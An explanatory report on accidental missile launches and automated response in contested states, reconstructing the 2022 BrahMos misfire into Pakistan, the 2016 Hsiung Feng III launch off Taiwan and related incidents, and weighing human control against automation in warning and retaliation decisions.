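# Accidental missile launches and automated response in contested states

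## Accidental launches, false alarms and the time left to decide

Militaries have launched missiles by accident, and warning systems have reported attacks that were not happening. India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan in March 2022. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Some engineers, officers and scholars hold that machines could handle such events better than people. Machines may save time and make fewer mistakes than tired or frightened people, but they may also spread an error from sensor to weapon faster than people can catch it.

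The dispute is sharpest in contested states, meaning states or territories whose sovereignty or borders another state challenges. These include Taiwan, the two Koreas and, because of Kashmir, India and Pakistan.

### Four events with four remedies

An *accidental launch* occurs when a missile is launched though nobody with authority meant to fire it. For example, a technician testing an ignition circuit might send a live missile over the border, believing the tube holds a dummy. In an *unauthorized launch*, somebody without authority fires on purpose, such as a battery commander who has decided that his government is too timid. A *false alarm* is a warning of an attack when no missile has been launched, as when a satellite sensor registers sunlight reflected off a cloud as rocket exhaust. A *mistaken launch* is an authorized launch that a leader orders because of a false alarm or a misread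 event, as when a president believes the satellite warning and orders retaliation.

Keeping live missiles and firing circuits apart helps prevent a launch caused by a technician's error. Once a missile is flying, its owner needs post-launch control, a means to destroy, disarm or divert it. Locks that open only with a code held by someone else guard against a rogue commander. Neither post-launch control nor code locks help with a false alarm, since there is no missile to destroy and nobody has broken a rule. The remedy is a second sensor and enough time to check it. A mistaken launch is the hardest to prevent with locks, because the order is valid and the codes are correct.

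*The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes an "always/never" requirement for American nuclear forces. (NC3 covers the systems that carry warnings to leaders and orders to forces.) A weapon must always fire when the president orders it and never fire by accident or without presidential authority. Accidental and unauthorized launches violate the "never" half. A mistaken launch, which the president orders in error, violates neither half, so a system that follows the rule perfectly will carry it out.

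An accidental missile launch can look like the first strike of a war to the country in the missile's path. Even a flawless warning system would report both as launches, because its sensors measure heat and motion, not intent. The country has to judge intent from other evidence, such as the state of relations, the number of missiles or a telephone call.

### From sensor to response

An early-warning system consists of the satellites, radars, computers and crews that detect launches and judge whether they are an attack. The American system is unusually well documented, partly because of a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained the instruction under freedom of information law. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026), by the institute's director, examines it in detail and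 notes that newer procedures may have replaced parts of it.

Infrared satellites automatically detect the heat of a rocket motor within minutes of liftoff, against a background that includes aurora and solar glare. Software then classifies the source, including whether it is a missile, what type it is, and whether it is one of the many test and space launches that threaten nobody. An operator can still decide whether to release a report. At the regional warning sites that Hayes describes, the operator must take two separate actions to do so in peacetime. In a crisis, the site commander may reduce that to one, which can remove a safeguard against mistakes when a mistake would be most dangerous.

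Radars do most of the *tracking*. The large American ones are in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain. They follow a missile through the middle of its flight while computers calculate its path, its point of impact and the minutes left. *Assessment* is the judgment of whether the tracked object is part of an attack. According to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, analytical tools compare the tracks with intelligence databases to estimate whether an alert is genuine, and human analysts verify the output. The commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, makes the formal assessment of whether North America is under attack.

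A person must then make the *decision*. In the United States, only the president can order nuclear use. India and Pakistan each have a command authority led by the prime minister. *Action* is again partly automatic. Once a person has decided, pre-programmed software can compose the authenticated order, and crews in silos, submarines and bombers carry it out.

A counter-launch is the firing of an interceptor or a retaliatory missile in response to a detected launch. The steps are much the same for an interceptor battery as for a nuclear response, except that the battery's crew or software, rather than the president, decides whether to fire.

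Dual phenomenology is a rule meant to keep a single faulty sensor from triggering a response. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) defines it as drawing on "two independent information sources using different physical principles", such as radar and infrared satellites. Two infrared satellites viewing the same spot from different angles can locate a missile better than one, but both detect heat, so what fools one may fool the other. Sunlight on clouds, for example, can fool infrared sensors but does not affect radar.

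Accounts differ on when a second sensor must confirm the threat. Saltini and colleagues write that the American system triggers an alert only when two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* places the requirement later, before a retaliatory strike. Either way, the rule causes delay, because a ground radar can't detect the missile until it climbs above the radar's horizon.

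According to the instruction, the rate of anomalous reports can be adjusted but never reduced to zero. A more sensitive detector catches more real launches but also reports more things that are not launches. For attacks on the American homeland, Strategic Command requires "unambiguous" warning. For short-range missiles aimed at forces abroad, it uses "assured" warning, which accepts more false reports in exchange for speed, since troops who take shelter unnecessarily lose little. Hayes reads this as a deliberate policy choice, and it seems sensible when the worst response to a false report is taking shelter. It is not sensible when the short-range missile may carry a nuclear warhead and the response may also be nuclear.

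### Four jobs for a machine, and where the person stands

People have proposed using machines to stop a country's own missile after an accidental launch, to sort real launches from false alarms, to fire interceptors at whatever the sensors detect, and to fire nuclear weapons in retaliation. These proposals are often grouped as "automation", but the consequences of an error differ enormously. A needless self-destruct command wastes a missile, a needless interceptor may bring down an airliner, and needless retaliation starts a nuclear war.

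Each job also allows for more or less human involvement. With a human *in the loop*, nothing fires until a person approves. With a human *on the loop*, the machine fires unless a person stops it, so it will launch if that person is too slow, confused or absent to intervene. With the human *out of the loop*, the machine fires without approval and nobody can step in.

Governments have mostly promised to keep nuclear weapons under human control, but the scope of their promises varies. The 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review*, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop nuclear use. That covers both the warning a president receives and the order a president gives. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed more narrowly on the need to "maintain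 human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". A president who approved a launch based on a machine's unchecked assessment would meet the 2024 commitment but arguably not the 2022 one. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025) finds broad agreement on human control but no clear definition yet of which actions must stay under it.

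A person may also approve a launch because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. Higgins (2025) argues in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* that this bias means human control over the final launch decision may not be enough. In a precedent from conventional warfare, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 although human operators were in the loop (Messmer, 2025, *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*).

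### Why contested states are harder

Besides the problem of distance, forces on both sides of a disputed border tend to stand at high readiness, and routine activity can hide an attack. Reuters' *Taiwan says warning time for any China attack is shortening* reports that Taiwan's military now uses some drills to prepare for a routine Chinese exercise turning into a real attack without notice. If the defenders expect this, they will be ready to interpret a stray missile during an exercise as an attack.

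Many missiles can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and a radar track does not show which. Command systems also mix the two roles. When one platform or headquarters serves both conventional and nuclear operations, which Saltini and colleagues call entanglement, an opponent struggles to tell which kind it is watching. They also note that India and Pakistan concentrate their command hubs near their political centres, which raises the fear that a single hit could disable the system. That fear gives leaders a reason to respond to a warning without waiting.

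If a missile's owner knows that a launch was an accident, it can say so at once, but this helps only if there is somebody to call and the other side believes it. Beijing does not recognise the government in Taipei, so it is doubtful that either would even have somebody to call.

Tracking can sometimes show whether a missile is a threat without anyone having to judge the launching state's intentions. When Chinese ballistic missiles flew over Taiwan in August 2022, Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense (2022) said that its forces had tracked them, predicted that they would land in the sea to the east and concluded that they posed no danger to the island. After its motor burns out, a ballistic missile is mostly in free fall, so trackers can predict roughly where it will land. A cruise missile, like the one India accidentally launched in 2022, flies under power and can turn, so its current course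 is weaker evidence of its target.

### How much time is left

The decision window is the time between a usable warning and the last moment to choose a response. Its estimated length is the flight time minus the time taken by detection and assessment.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative puts the flight time of an intercontinental missile from the Soviet Union to the United States at about thirty minutes, and that of a submarine-launched missile on a low trajectory at about ten. A Pakistani Shaheen would reach New Delhi in about seven minutes, and an Indian Pralay would reach Islamabad in less than six. Detecting and assessing a launch takes up part of that time. According to Scientific American, an early-warning radar of the kind India has bought from Israel could fix a missile's course within 110 seconds of launch, and American specialists once needed eight minutes to establish that a warning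 of a Soviet launch was false.

For Taiwan and Korea, distance can be used to estimate a missile's flight time roughly. A missile launched at 45 degrees over flat, airless ground stays up for √(2R/g) seconds, where R is the range in metres and g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. By this formula, a missile would take about 190 seconds to cross the 180 kilometres of the Taiwan Strait and about 200 seconds to travel the roughly 195 kilometres from Pyongyang to Seoul. The formula leaves out the powered part of the flight, so it somewhat underestimates flight times, including the little over six minutes it gives for the 690 kilometres between Islamabad and New Delhi.

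| Path | Flight time | Left after 110 seconds to fix the course | Left after eight more minutes of checking | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia to the United States, intercontinental missile | about 30 min | about 28 min | about 20 min | NTI |
| Submarine to the United States, low trajectory | about 10 min | about 8 min | almost none | NTI |
| Pakistan to New Delhi, Shaheen | about 7 min | about 5 min | none | NTI |
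| India to Islamabad, Pralay | under 6 min | about 4 min | none | NTI |
| Pakistani air base to New Delhi, low trajectory | as little as 5 min | about 3 min | none | Scientific American |
| Across the Taiwan Strait, 180 km | about 3 min | under 1½ min | none | calculated from distance |
| Pyongyang to Seoul, about 195 km | about 3 min | about 1½ min | none | calculated from distance |

These numbers are rough because the 110 seconds come from one type of radar and the eight minutes from one episode. The table uses them in every row only to make the rows comparable. The order must also reach the forces, and the weapons must launch, before time runs out. Higgins gives a similar estimate for the American case, with potentially less than twenty minutes to decide. Missiles fired from deep inside China would take longer than the table shows. An old South China Morning Post article, *On the defensive*,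 reported that analysts expected a US$752 million radar to give Taiwan only about six minutes of extra reaction time.

Cruise missiles further widen the range of estimated flight times in South Asia. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* gives two to five minutes for a BrahMos from northern or central India to reach Pakistani territory, and ten to fifteen for Pakistan's slower cruise missiles going the other way. CISS, a Pakistani think tank, puts the flight time between the two countries at less than three minutes, which fits a fast missile fired near the border better than one flying from capital to capital.

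Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2003), in *Early Warning in South Asia*, calculated missile flight times as short as 300 seconds between India and Pakistan and found that radars and infrared satellites would give roughly equal warning. At best, leaders would have enough time to confirm that the signal was genuine, but not to consult or deliberate. Any response would therefore have to be predetermined and automatic, and if that response were a nuclear launch, false alarms would create a significant likelihood of accidental war. This argument applies to states that plan to launch on warning, which means retaliating on sensor evidence before the incoming weapons arrive. A state able and willing to retaliate after impact does not face the same deadline, though whether states should wait is disputed.

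A faster computer might shorten the time spent on checking, but it cannot make a missile rise into a radar's view any sooner. If software did eight minutes of checking in a few seconds, an American president would have about 28 minutes to decide instead of 20, and an Indian prime minister would have three to five instead of none. Messmer counts the extra time as a real benefit, provided that leaders use it to think. SIPRI (2025) sees a risk that faster systems will push decision makers to react faster and miscalculate. In New Delhi or Islamabad, those three to five minutes would also be the only time available to notice a software error.

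## India and Pakistan: the stray BrahMos of 2022 and the strike on Nur Khan in 2025

On the evening of 9 March 2022, Pakistan's air force tracked a missile for just under seven minutes before it crashed near a small town in Punjab. India had accidentally launched the missile, a BrahMos, during an inspection. It killed nobody, and Pakistan did not fire back. In May 2025 India deliberately struck Pakistan's Nur Khan air base, reportedly with the same type of missile. A Pakistani official later said that his side had less than a minute to judge what the missile carried. The two missiles would have looked much alike on radar, so any rule for an automatic response has to account for both accidental launches and deliberate strikes.

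### Six minutes and 46 seconds

The BrahMos is a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia. *Flying Under The Radar*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reconstructs the evening of the launch from official statements, press reports and videos. The Indian Air Force's inspection directorate was carrying out an audit at the time. Somebody appears to have loaded target coordinates and mid-flight turning points into the missile's guidance system, either for that audit or for a separate exercise. Pakistan's military later gave exact times for most of what followed.

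| Pakistan time | Seconds after detection | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 18:43:43 | 0 | Pakistan's air force detects a fast object near Sirsa, 104 km inside India, flying southwest |
| not given | roughly 80 to 145 (estimated from speed) | After 70 to 80 km, the object turns northwest, towards Pakistan |
| 18:46:45 | 182 | It crosses the border |
| 18:50:29 | 406 | It crashes near Mian Channu |

Until it turned, the missile seemed to be heading for the Mahajan firing range in the Indian state of Rajasthan, which Pakistani officials took to be its original destination. Its track therefore looked threatening to Pakistan for between four and five and a half minutes.

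Pakistan put the missile's speed at Mach 2.5 to Mach 3, which is hard to reconcile with the times it reported. The missile covered 124 kilometres inside Pakistan in 3 minutes 44 seconds, an average of about 550 metres per second. The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation* (2023) gives its height as some 40,000 feet, where sound travels at roughly 295 metres per second, so the average was a little under Mach 1.9. The Indian newspaper The Tribune reported 3,200 kilometres an hour, or about 890 metres per second, at which the missile would have covered the same distance in about 140 seconds. It may have slowed as it came down, or flown a longer path than Pakistan measured. Software that assumed The Tribune's figure would have predicted the impact almost a minute and a half too early.

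Sources also differ slightly on how far Mian Channu is from the border. The Wire puts it at 124 kilometres, while the Federation of American Scientists puts it at slightly more than 100 kilometres and treats 124 kilometres as the distance flown. Both could be roughly right if the missile crossed the border at an angle.

Accounts of the launch site differ more seriously. Pakistan's military named Sirsa, in Haryana. Its foreign office said the object had entered from Suratgarh, in Rajasthan, though that may only be where it crossed the border. *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (Bloomberg News, 2022) cites people in India familiar with the matter, who said the missile was launched from Ambala, about 200 kilometres north of New Delhi. The Federation finds Ambala more likely, because there is a known BrahMos base nearby and none near Sirsa, which is almost 175 kilometres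 from Ambala. If the missile flew from Ambala past Sirsa, it had been in the air for three to five minutes before Pakistan noticed it.

Indian defence sources also disputed Pakistan's map of the route, saying that the missile had followed the path it would take in a war and that "certain factors" had kept its preset target out of danger. The Federation suggests that the crew had loaded wartime turning points but had not yet selected a target. That would resemble the practice of nuclear states that aim their missiles at the open ocean in peacetime, and would explain why a precision missile hit the wall of a house.

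### A malfunction, three dismissals and a connector

On 11 March, India's defence ministry said that "a technical malfunction led to the accidental firing of a missile" during routine maintenance, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). Four days later the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, told parliament that the military was reviewing its procedures, but he did not mention the malfunction. Serving officers told The Wire that they took the omission as a hint of human error. The launch also happened after dark, when crews seldom do routine maintenance.

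On 23 August the air force announced that a court of inquiry, an internal fact-finding panel, had blamed three officers for departing from standard procedure. The government dismissed all three that day (Kadidal, 2022, *India fires three officers for accidental BrahMos launch*). India had a commercial reason to prefer this explanation. It had recently agreed to sell BrahMos batteries to the Philippines for about $375 million, and a careless crew would alarm a customer less than a missile that could launch by itself. The finding may still be correct, but India's interest in the sale is a reason to seek independent evidence.

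Some of that evidence emerged because one of the dismissed officers, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, went to court. In *Ex-Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma versus Union of India & Ors* (2023), the Delhi High Court refused to suspend his dismissal but told the government to answer his petition. By March 2024, the air force had replied with a far more specific account than any it had published, and the court was waiting only for Sharma's rejoinder.

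The air force told the court that the missile's combat connectors "remained connected to the junction box", The Economic Times reported. Combat connectors carry commands and status signals between a missile and its launcher, and the junction box is where those lines meet. A convoy was due to drive to another location as part of the inspection, and its commander failed to make sure beforehand that every missile on the launch vehicle was disconnected. The court of inquiry, which heard 16 witnesses, treated this as a breach of a procedure dating from March 2021.

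A connected missile still needs a launch command. The air force said that the officer commanding the launch vehicle committed an "unsafe act" by launching, and that crew members who knew about the connectors failed to stop him. NDTV (2023) described the occasion as a simulation exercise. Most likely, the crew was practicing a firing sequence on a launcher that could still pass the command to a real missile.

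Sharma disputed who was to blame, alleging that an air commodore and a squadron leader had overridden safety pop-ups and ignored a bright red warning about firing a live weapon. The air force called his allegations against the air commodore baseless and said that Sharma himself had been inside the vehicle, watching. In his rejoinder, which The Week covered in *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024), he said that the written procedure was unclear about who had to disconnect the missiles after a health check. He added that the commanding officer had briefed the crew on a mission with one missile, but that the mission demonstrated that day had three, and that nobody had told him of the change.

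If Sharma is right about the pop-ups, the launcher's software detected the danger and people dismissed the warning. That is a fair argument for automation, at least for a lock that blocks a launch during an inspection instead of displaying a message. But the BrahMos already had locks. A former Indian navy test pilot pointed out in The Quint's *BrahMos ‘Misfire’* (2022) that a launch requires more than one operator and has to clear a series of mechanical and electronic interlocks. Crews must be able to open all of them quickly in a war, and they practise doing so during inspections of readiness for war.

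No criminal trial has tested the competing accounts of the launch. The government told the court that a court martial would be "inexpedient" because the case was sensitive, according to Scroll's *Accidental firing of missile into Pakistan caused loss of Rs 24 crore*. It dismissed the officers under the doctrine that they serve at the president's pleasure. Both sides had completed their pleadings by May 2024. On 7 April 2025 the Delhi High Court noted that neither had filed written submissions and postponed the case until 4 September, so three years after the launch no judge had ruled on those accounts.

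### The argument that India meant it

Some Pakistani analysts do not accept that the launch was an accident. Kazmi, research director at the Center for International Strategic Studies in Islamabad, makes the fullest case. Kazmi argues that crews normally move missiles in an inert state, but this one was live, according to Sharma's petition. Kazmi also argues that the BrahMos has so many safeguards that a crew error is very unlikely to launch one, and that it is so accurate that somebody must have programmed it to land at Mian Channu. On this view, India wanted to see how Pakistan would react.

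Fakhar (2022), in *BrahMos misadventure*, treats a deliberate launch as one of two possibilities and relies more on political evidence. India had carried out what it called surgical strikes on Pakistan in 2016 and 2019, and weeks before the launch the chief minister of Uttar Pradesh had linked the BrahMos to the next such strike. On this reading, the stray missile could have been a rehearsal for that strike.

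Kazmi's technical points are weaker evidence against an accident than they appear. Sharma's phrase fits an accident just as well, because an accidental launch also requires a live missile. Safeguards make an accident unlikely, but a crew practising a launch deliberately works through them. The missile's accuracy shows that it followed its program, but a program loaded for an exercise would have taken it to the same place. Kazmi also separates "inadvertent" launches, caused by carelessness, from "accidental" ones, caused by chance, and rules out only chance. This report counts both as accidental launches.

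It's also hard to see what India gained. The missile hit nothing of military value. It gave Pakistan the wreckage of a weapon whose workings India had kept secret, and The Wire reported that Indian planners expected China to learn from it too. The Philippines asked for an explanation. A government lawyer told the Delhi High Court that the launch had embarrassed India and could have led to war.

The US State Department said it had no indication of anything but an accident, as NDTV reported in *Indian Missile Accident Nearly Led to Pak Retaliation* (2022). The United States is friendly to India, so its statement is limited evidence. Sharma's account is stronger evidence. He lost his career and is suing the government, so he has every reason to reveal a secret order if there was one, but he blames muddled procedures and his superiors.

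Pakistan's government called the launch highly irresponsible, rejected the inquiry's findings and demanded a joint investigation, which India never accepted. The government did not go as far as Kazmi, but it complained, much as Sharma does, that India was using individual error to cover "systemic loopholes".

### What held Pakistan back

Bloomberg News reported that Pakistan had prepared to retaliate with a similar missile but held back because an initial assessment suggested that something was amiss. The report attributed this only to unnamed people. India's air force and defence ministry declined to comment, and Pakistan's army and foreign ministry did not immediately respond. Bloomberg did not say when the preparations began or what had looked wrong. According to Kazmi, Pakistan has only subsonic cruise missiles, so the weapon could not have been very similar to the supersonic BrahMos.

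The public record supports a milder account of Pakistan's response. Its air defence centre grounded all military and civilian aircraft for nearly six hours and reportedly kept forward bases and strike aircraft on high alert until 14 March. Pakistani officers confirmed in general terms that they had taken tactical measures. When asked why they had not shot the missile down, they said that wartime measures differ from peacetime ones.

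That answer may be partly a polite way of saying that they couldn't. The Wire cited experts who said Pakistan's newest long-range air defence system, the Chinese HQ-9/P, had a range of only about 25 kilometres against cruise missiles. Christopher Clary, a specialist on South Asia, told Bloomberg that Pakistan would have had at most a few minutes, and perhaps only seconds, to coordinate a response.

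Several facts suggested that this was not an attack, though some became known only when the missile hit the ground. Only one missile arrived, it did not explode, and it landed far from any important military or political site. Kimball (2022), in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*, adds that relations were fairly calm. A Pakistani commander who waited until 18:51 would have had much better evidence than one who acted at 18:47, and would have lost nothing by waiting because the missile was harmless. Waiting would have been much more harmful if the missile had carried a warhead and struck a headquarters.

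### Two days of silence

India could have supplied the missing information over the hotline between the two armies' directors general of military operations, the officers who run day-to-day operations. Pakistani officials and Bloomberg's sources said that India did not use it. Bloomberg's sources said that Indian air force officers were busy shutting down their missile systems to prevent further launches. Some Indian press accounts claimed that the relevant Pakistani authorities had been told, but did not say who had told them or when. Pakistan publicly disclosed the incident on 10 March. India did not admit the launch until 11 March, about 48 hours after it happened.

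India would have found it difficult to call Pakistan within the first few minutes, even if it had wanted to, because the crew had to realise what it had done and tell its superiors, who then had to authorise the call. But an explanation at 19:30 would have been useful. Pakistan kept its bases on alert for days, and the longer India stayed silent, the harder it became to believe that the launch was an accident.

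No treaty required India to call Pakistan about the launch. A 2005 agreement requires each country's defence ministry to give the other at least 72 hours' notice of a ballistic missile flight test. Kimball notes that it also bars both countries from letting tests land close to the border or the Line of Control, the ceasefire line in Kashmir. The agreement does not cover cruise missiles, so India would not have had to give notice even of a planned BrahMos test. Extending it to cruise missiles would not have helped on 9 March, because India could not have given advance notice of an accident. The important gap was the lack of a duty to report an unplanned launch at once, which is one of the proposals for new agreements discussed later.

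### Nur Khan, 10 May 2025

The next BrahMos crisis came during a four-day war in May 2025. In April, gunmen had killed 26 civilians at Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed a Pakistan-based group and bombed sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir in early May, and the two countries then exchanged missiles, drones and artillery fire. According to Indian Defense News' *Pakistan’s Missiles Targeting Delhi Triggered India’s Deadly BrahMos Strikes In Operation Sindoor* (2026), which retells an Indian television documentary, Indian air defences intercepted a Pakistani missile bound for Delhi at about 1:30 a.m. on 10 May. It came down near Sirsa, where Pakistan had first detected the stray BrahMos three years earlier. India then struck eleven Pakistani bases, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi.

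Nur Khan is close to Pakistan's military headquarters and to the Strategic Plans Division, which oversees its nuclear forces. *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025) cites a New York Times report that the strike there particularly worried senior American officials. A missile heading for Nur Khan could have been an attack on an airfield or the start of an attempt to destroy Pakistan's nuclear command.

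Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, later said that the military had 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether the incoming BrahMos carried a nuclear warhead. OHeraldo's *Moment of Crisis*, a syndicated story, describes this as a public acknowledgement but gives neither the date nor the occasion, and it includes no radar data or second witness. Sanaullah is a politician with an interest in making India look reckless, so his figure is best treated as an unconfirmed claim.

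Sanaullah's claim is at least physically possible. At the speeds reported for 2022, a BrahMos covers between 17 and 40 kilometres in 30 to 45 seconds. Pakistan tracked the stray missile for far longer than that, so either its radars detected the Nur Khan missile much later or Sanaullah was counting only the time after the missile's target became clear. An HQ-9/P can reportedly engage a cruise missile within 25 kilometres, a distance a BrahMos would cross in 28 to 45 seconds. The match may be a coincidence, or Sanaullah's number may have begun as an estimate of the time left to shoot the missile down.

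A faster computer would not have helped much with the judgment he described, because a radar track does not show which warhead a missile carries. Software would have had to rely on what its designers had entered about that type of missile. US Air Force intelligence lists the BrahMos as conventional, and the Federation of American Scientists knows of no public evidence that it can carry a nuclear weapon. Kazmi and Fakhar both call it nuclear-capable. A Pakistani database built on their view would flag every BrahMos as a possible nuclear attack.

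Pakistan answered that day with conventional attacks on Indian air bases and BrahMos storage sites. This time the two sides used the hotline, but slowly. According to India, the Pakistani director general of military operations asked to speak to his counterpart at about 9 a.m., and technical trouble delayed the call until 3:30 p.m. Pakistan disputes that it asked first. Two generals arranging a ceasefire can tolerate a delay of six and a half hours, but a call that late would be useless for explaining a missile already in flight.

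India's former chief of defence staff, Anil Chauhan, said that an Israeli-designed Harop accidentally hit Pakistan's Kirana Hills, an area linked to its nuclear programme, during the same war, as The New Indian Express reported in *Low on fuel, Indian Harop accidentally hit Pakistan’s Kirana Hills nuke facility*. The Harop is a loitering munition, a drone that circles in search of a target and dives onto it. By his account, India had sent this one to destroy radars near Sargodha, but it found none, ran low on fuel and came down about ten kilometres to the north. Chauhan has an obvious reason to deny a deliberate attack on a nuclear site. If he is right, though, an intentional launch ended in an accidental strike, and nobody watching the drone descend during a war could have been expected to know it was an accident.

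### The 2022 flight under two automatic rules

Kazmi raises the possibility that Pakistan could launch on warning after detecting a BrahMos, but doubts that such short flight times allow it. Automation is the obvious way to respond in time. If Pakistan had had a system in March 2022 that automatically fired a conventional missile at an Indian base whenever a hostile missile crossed the border, it would have fired at 18:46:45, almost four minutes before the stray BrahMos hit a wall. India would then have faced a deliberate attack, possibly before its political leaders had heard about the accident that caused it.

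A more careful designer might have the system fire only if two or more missiles crossed together. Under that condition it would not have fired in 2022, but partly by luck. The air force told the court that the connectors of all the missiles on the launcher should have been off and were not, and Sharma says that the demonstrated mission had three missiles. A slightly worse accident, in which a second missile also launched, would have met the condition. The condition would also let an enemy fire one missile at a headquarters without setting off the system, so a government worried about a surprise attack might not accept it.

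People would have to enter the state of relations into an automated response system. Kimball called March 2022 a time of relative calm, but NDTV reported that month that ties had been at a historic low since 2019. Both descriptions are defensible, and a system set to "hostile" would have treated the missile very differently from one set to "calm". In May 2025 any honest operator would have chosen "hostile", and a stray missile then would have triggered the retaliation.

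The system could not have detected before impact that the missile would not explode. Accounts still conflict on whether it carried a warhead. Pakistan's military called it "certainly unarmed", and some Indian reports described a practice missile without a warhead. Bloomberg's sources said that it did not arm itself because it never reached its intended destination, which suggests that there was something to arm. A rule that waited for an explosion would have prevented a mistaken response in this case, but such a rule means accepting the first hit. For a conventional missile that is usually tolerable, and waiting leaves time for a person to decide.

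Automatic interception would have been much better. Destroying a missile over Pakistan kills nobody in India, and it is the right response whether the launch was an accident or an attack. The system would have needed only to rule out an airliner, not to assess relations between the two countries, the number of missiles or the type of warhead. That would have been easy with the BrahMos, because no airliner flies at close to twice the speed of sound. But a missed shot or falling debris could have hit another aircraft. India had issued no warning to pilots, and flight-tracking data showed several civilian aircraft close to the missile's path.

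Even if Pakistan had fired an interceptor, it might have missed. A battery with a reach of about 25 kilometres has to be close to the missile's path, and Mian Channu is not an obvious place to put one. At Nur Khan, Pakistan was already at war and had strong reasons to defend the base, yet Indian officers say that all their weapons got through.

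## Stray missiles in Taiwan, Cyprus, Israel and Poland

Between 2016 and 2022, four other stray missiles came down off Taiwan and in northern Cyprus, Israel and Poland, killing three people in total. Only the missile off Taiwan was launched by accident. Air-defence crews fired the other three on purpose at aircraft or missiles, and all three flew on into another country.

### Taiwan: a practice run in combat mode

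The Hsiung Feng III is a supersonic anti-ship missile that Taiwan builds itself. On 1 July 2016 the crew of a small warship, the Jin Jiang, were preparing for its annual evaluation at the Zuoying naval base in Kaohsiung. Taiwan's Control Yuan, in *彈劾案文*, its impeachment of the officers responsible, gives an almost minute-by-minute account of the morning. (The Control Yuan is the branch of government that investigates officials.)

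The ship had four missile positions but only two simulators, devices that take the firing signal and prevent a launch. A missile needs a firing connector, the plug that carries the launch order. The manual prohibited crews from plugging one into a live missile unless they meant to fire it. Chen Ming-hsiu, the chief petty officer in charge of fire control, thought the evaluation required everything to be ready, so the crew plugged in all four positions, including two with live missiles.

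Then the console's display failed. Chen had the connectors removed, and a sailor left them in the radar room, where Petty Officer Kao Chia-chun found them and plugged them back in. After the repair, Chen put the console in combat mode to test the circuits, told Kao to enter two simulated targets, and left the room for five to seven minutes to report the repair and drink some water. While he was away, Kao practised the firing sequence, which would have been harmless in training mode.

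The Control Yuan's investigation report, *調查報告*, adds that Kao chose an attack mode in which two missiles arrive together, and the software automatically selected missiles 1 and 3. Missile 1 had a simulator and did not launch, but missile 3 was live and launched at 8:15. Missile 2 also had a simulator, so neither missile would have launched if the software had selected 1 and 2.

The console had shown that missile 3 was live and ready to fire, but Kao, who had slept for about four hours, did not notice. This resembles the ignored warnings alleged in the BrahMos case and supports the same argument for a lock instead of a warning. The console made the mistake easier by restarting in the last mode used instead of training mode. According to Taipei Times' *Ministry seeks to debunk missile launch conspiracies* (2016), the missile has no launch key. Chen Wei-han reported in *MND explains cause of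 missile incident* that the navy promised to redesign the system.

Carelessness that morning only partly explains the launch. The evaluation form specified simulators and training mode until 2013, but later versions dropped this wording. The Jin Jiang's crew had plugged in live missiles three years in a row, and no examiner had objected.

The missile flew for about two minutes to the waters near Penghu where Kao had placed his simulated target. Central News Agency's *Poor discipline blamed for Navy's July missile accident* (2016) puts the distance at 40 nautical miles (74 kilometres). The missile tore through a fishing boat, killing the captain, Huang Wen-chung, and injuring the three other men aboard. The warhead did not explode, which the defence ministry attributed to the boat's light structure. The ministry said the navy fits a self-destruct mechanism only for formal exercises, so this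 missile had none. A manual self-destruct would have been hard to use in time. Officers began telephoning their superiors at 8:16, and the navy set up its emergency centre at 8:17, at about the moment of impact.

The missile's origin was clear, but establishing whom it had hit took longer. At a 10:30 news conference, the navy's chief of staff said that the missile had fallen into the sea without crossing the median line of the Taiwan Strait, Central News Agency's *Missile fired by mistake did not cross Taiwan Strait median line* (2016) reported. The authorities confirmed the death that afternoon. In 2017 a Kaohsiung court sentenced Kao, Chen and the ship's weapons officer to between 14 months and two years in prison, according to Liberty Times.

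Beijing responded verbally. Taipei Times (2016) reported that Zhang Zhijun, China's top official for Taiwan, demanded a "responsible" explanation and linked the accident to a political dispute. He said the accident came when Beijing was stressing peaceful relations on the basis of the "1992 consensus", a formula about both sides belonging to one China. Taiwan's new president had declined to endorse it.

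Zhang said that he "had no information" when asked whether Taipei had notified his office. A Taiwanese official replied two days later that Taipei had used every available channel, according to The China Post's *Taiwan used all means to notify China of missile mishap* (2016). Taiwan's security bureau said that Beijing had sent no direct response, Liberty Times reported. Taipei therefore had ways to contact Beijing but could not make it acknowledge the message. The Control Yuan also criticised the defence ministry for reporting only through the national security chain and not to other ministries, although the launch could have provoked a military conflict with China.

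### Northern Cyprus: a missile that nobody announced

At about 1 a.m. on 1 July 2019, a Syrian air-defence missile came down near Taşkent (also known as Vouno), a village about 20 kilometres northeast of Nicosia. *Syrian Antiair Missile Falls in Cyprus* (Candurra, 2019) gives the date as 30 June, which is correct in Greenwich time. The missile was an S-200, a large, long-range Soviet design. It missed Israeli jets that were attacking Syria that night and kept going. It set the hills on fire, and the authorities evacuated some homes, but nobody was hurt.

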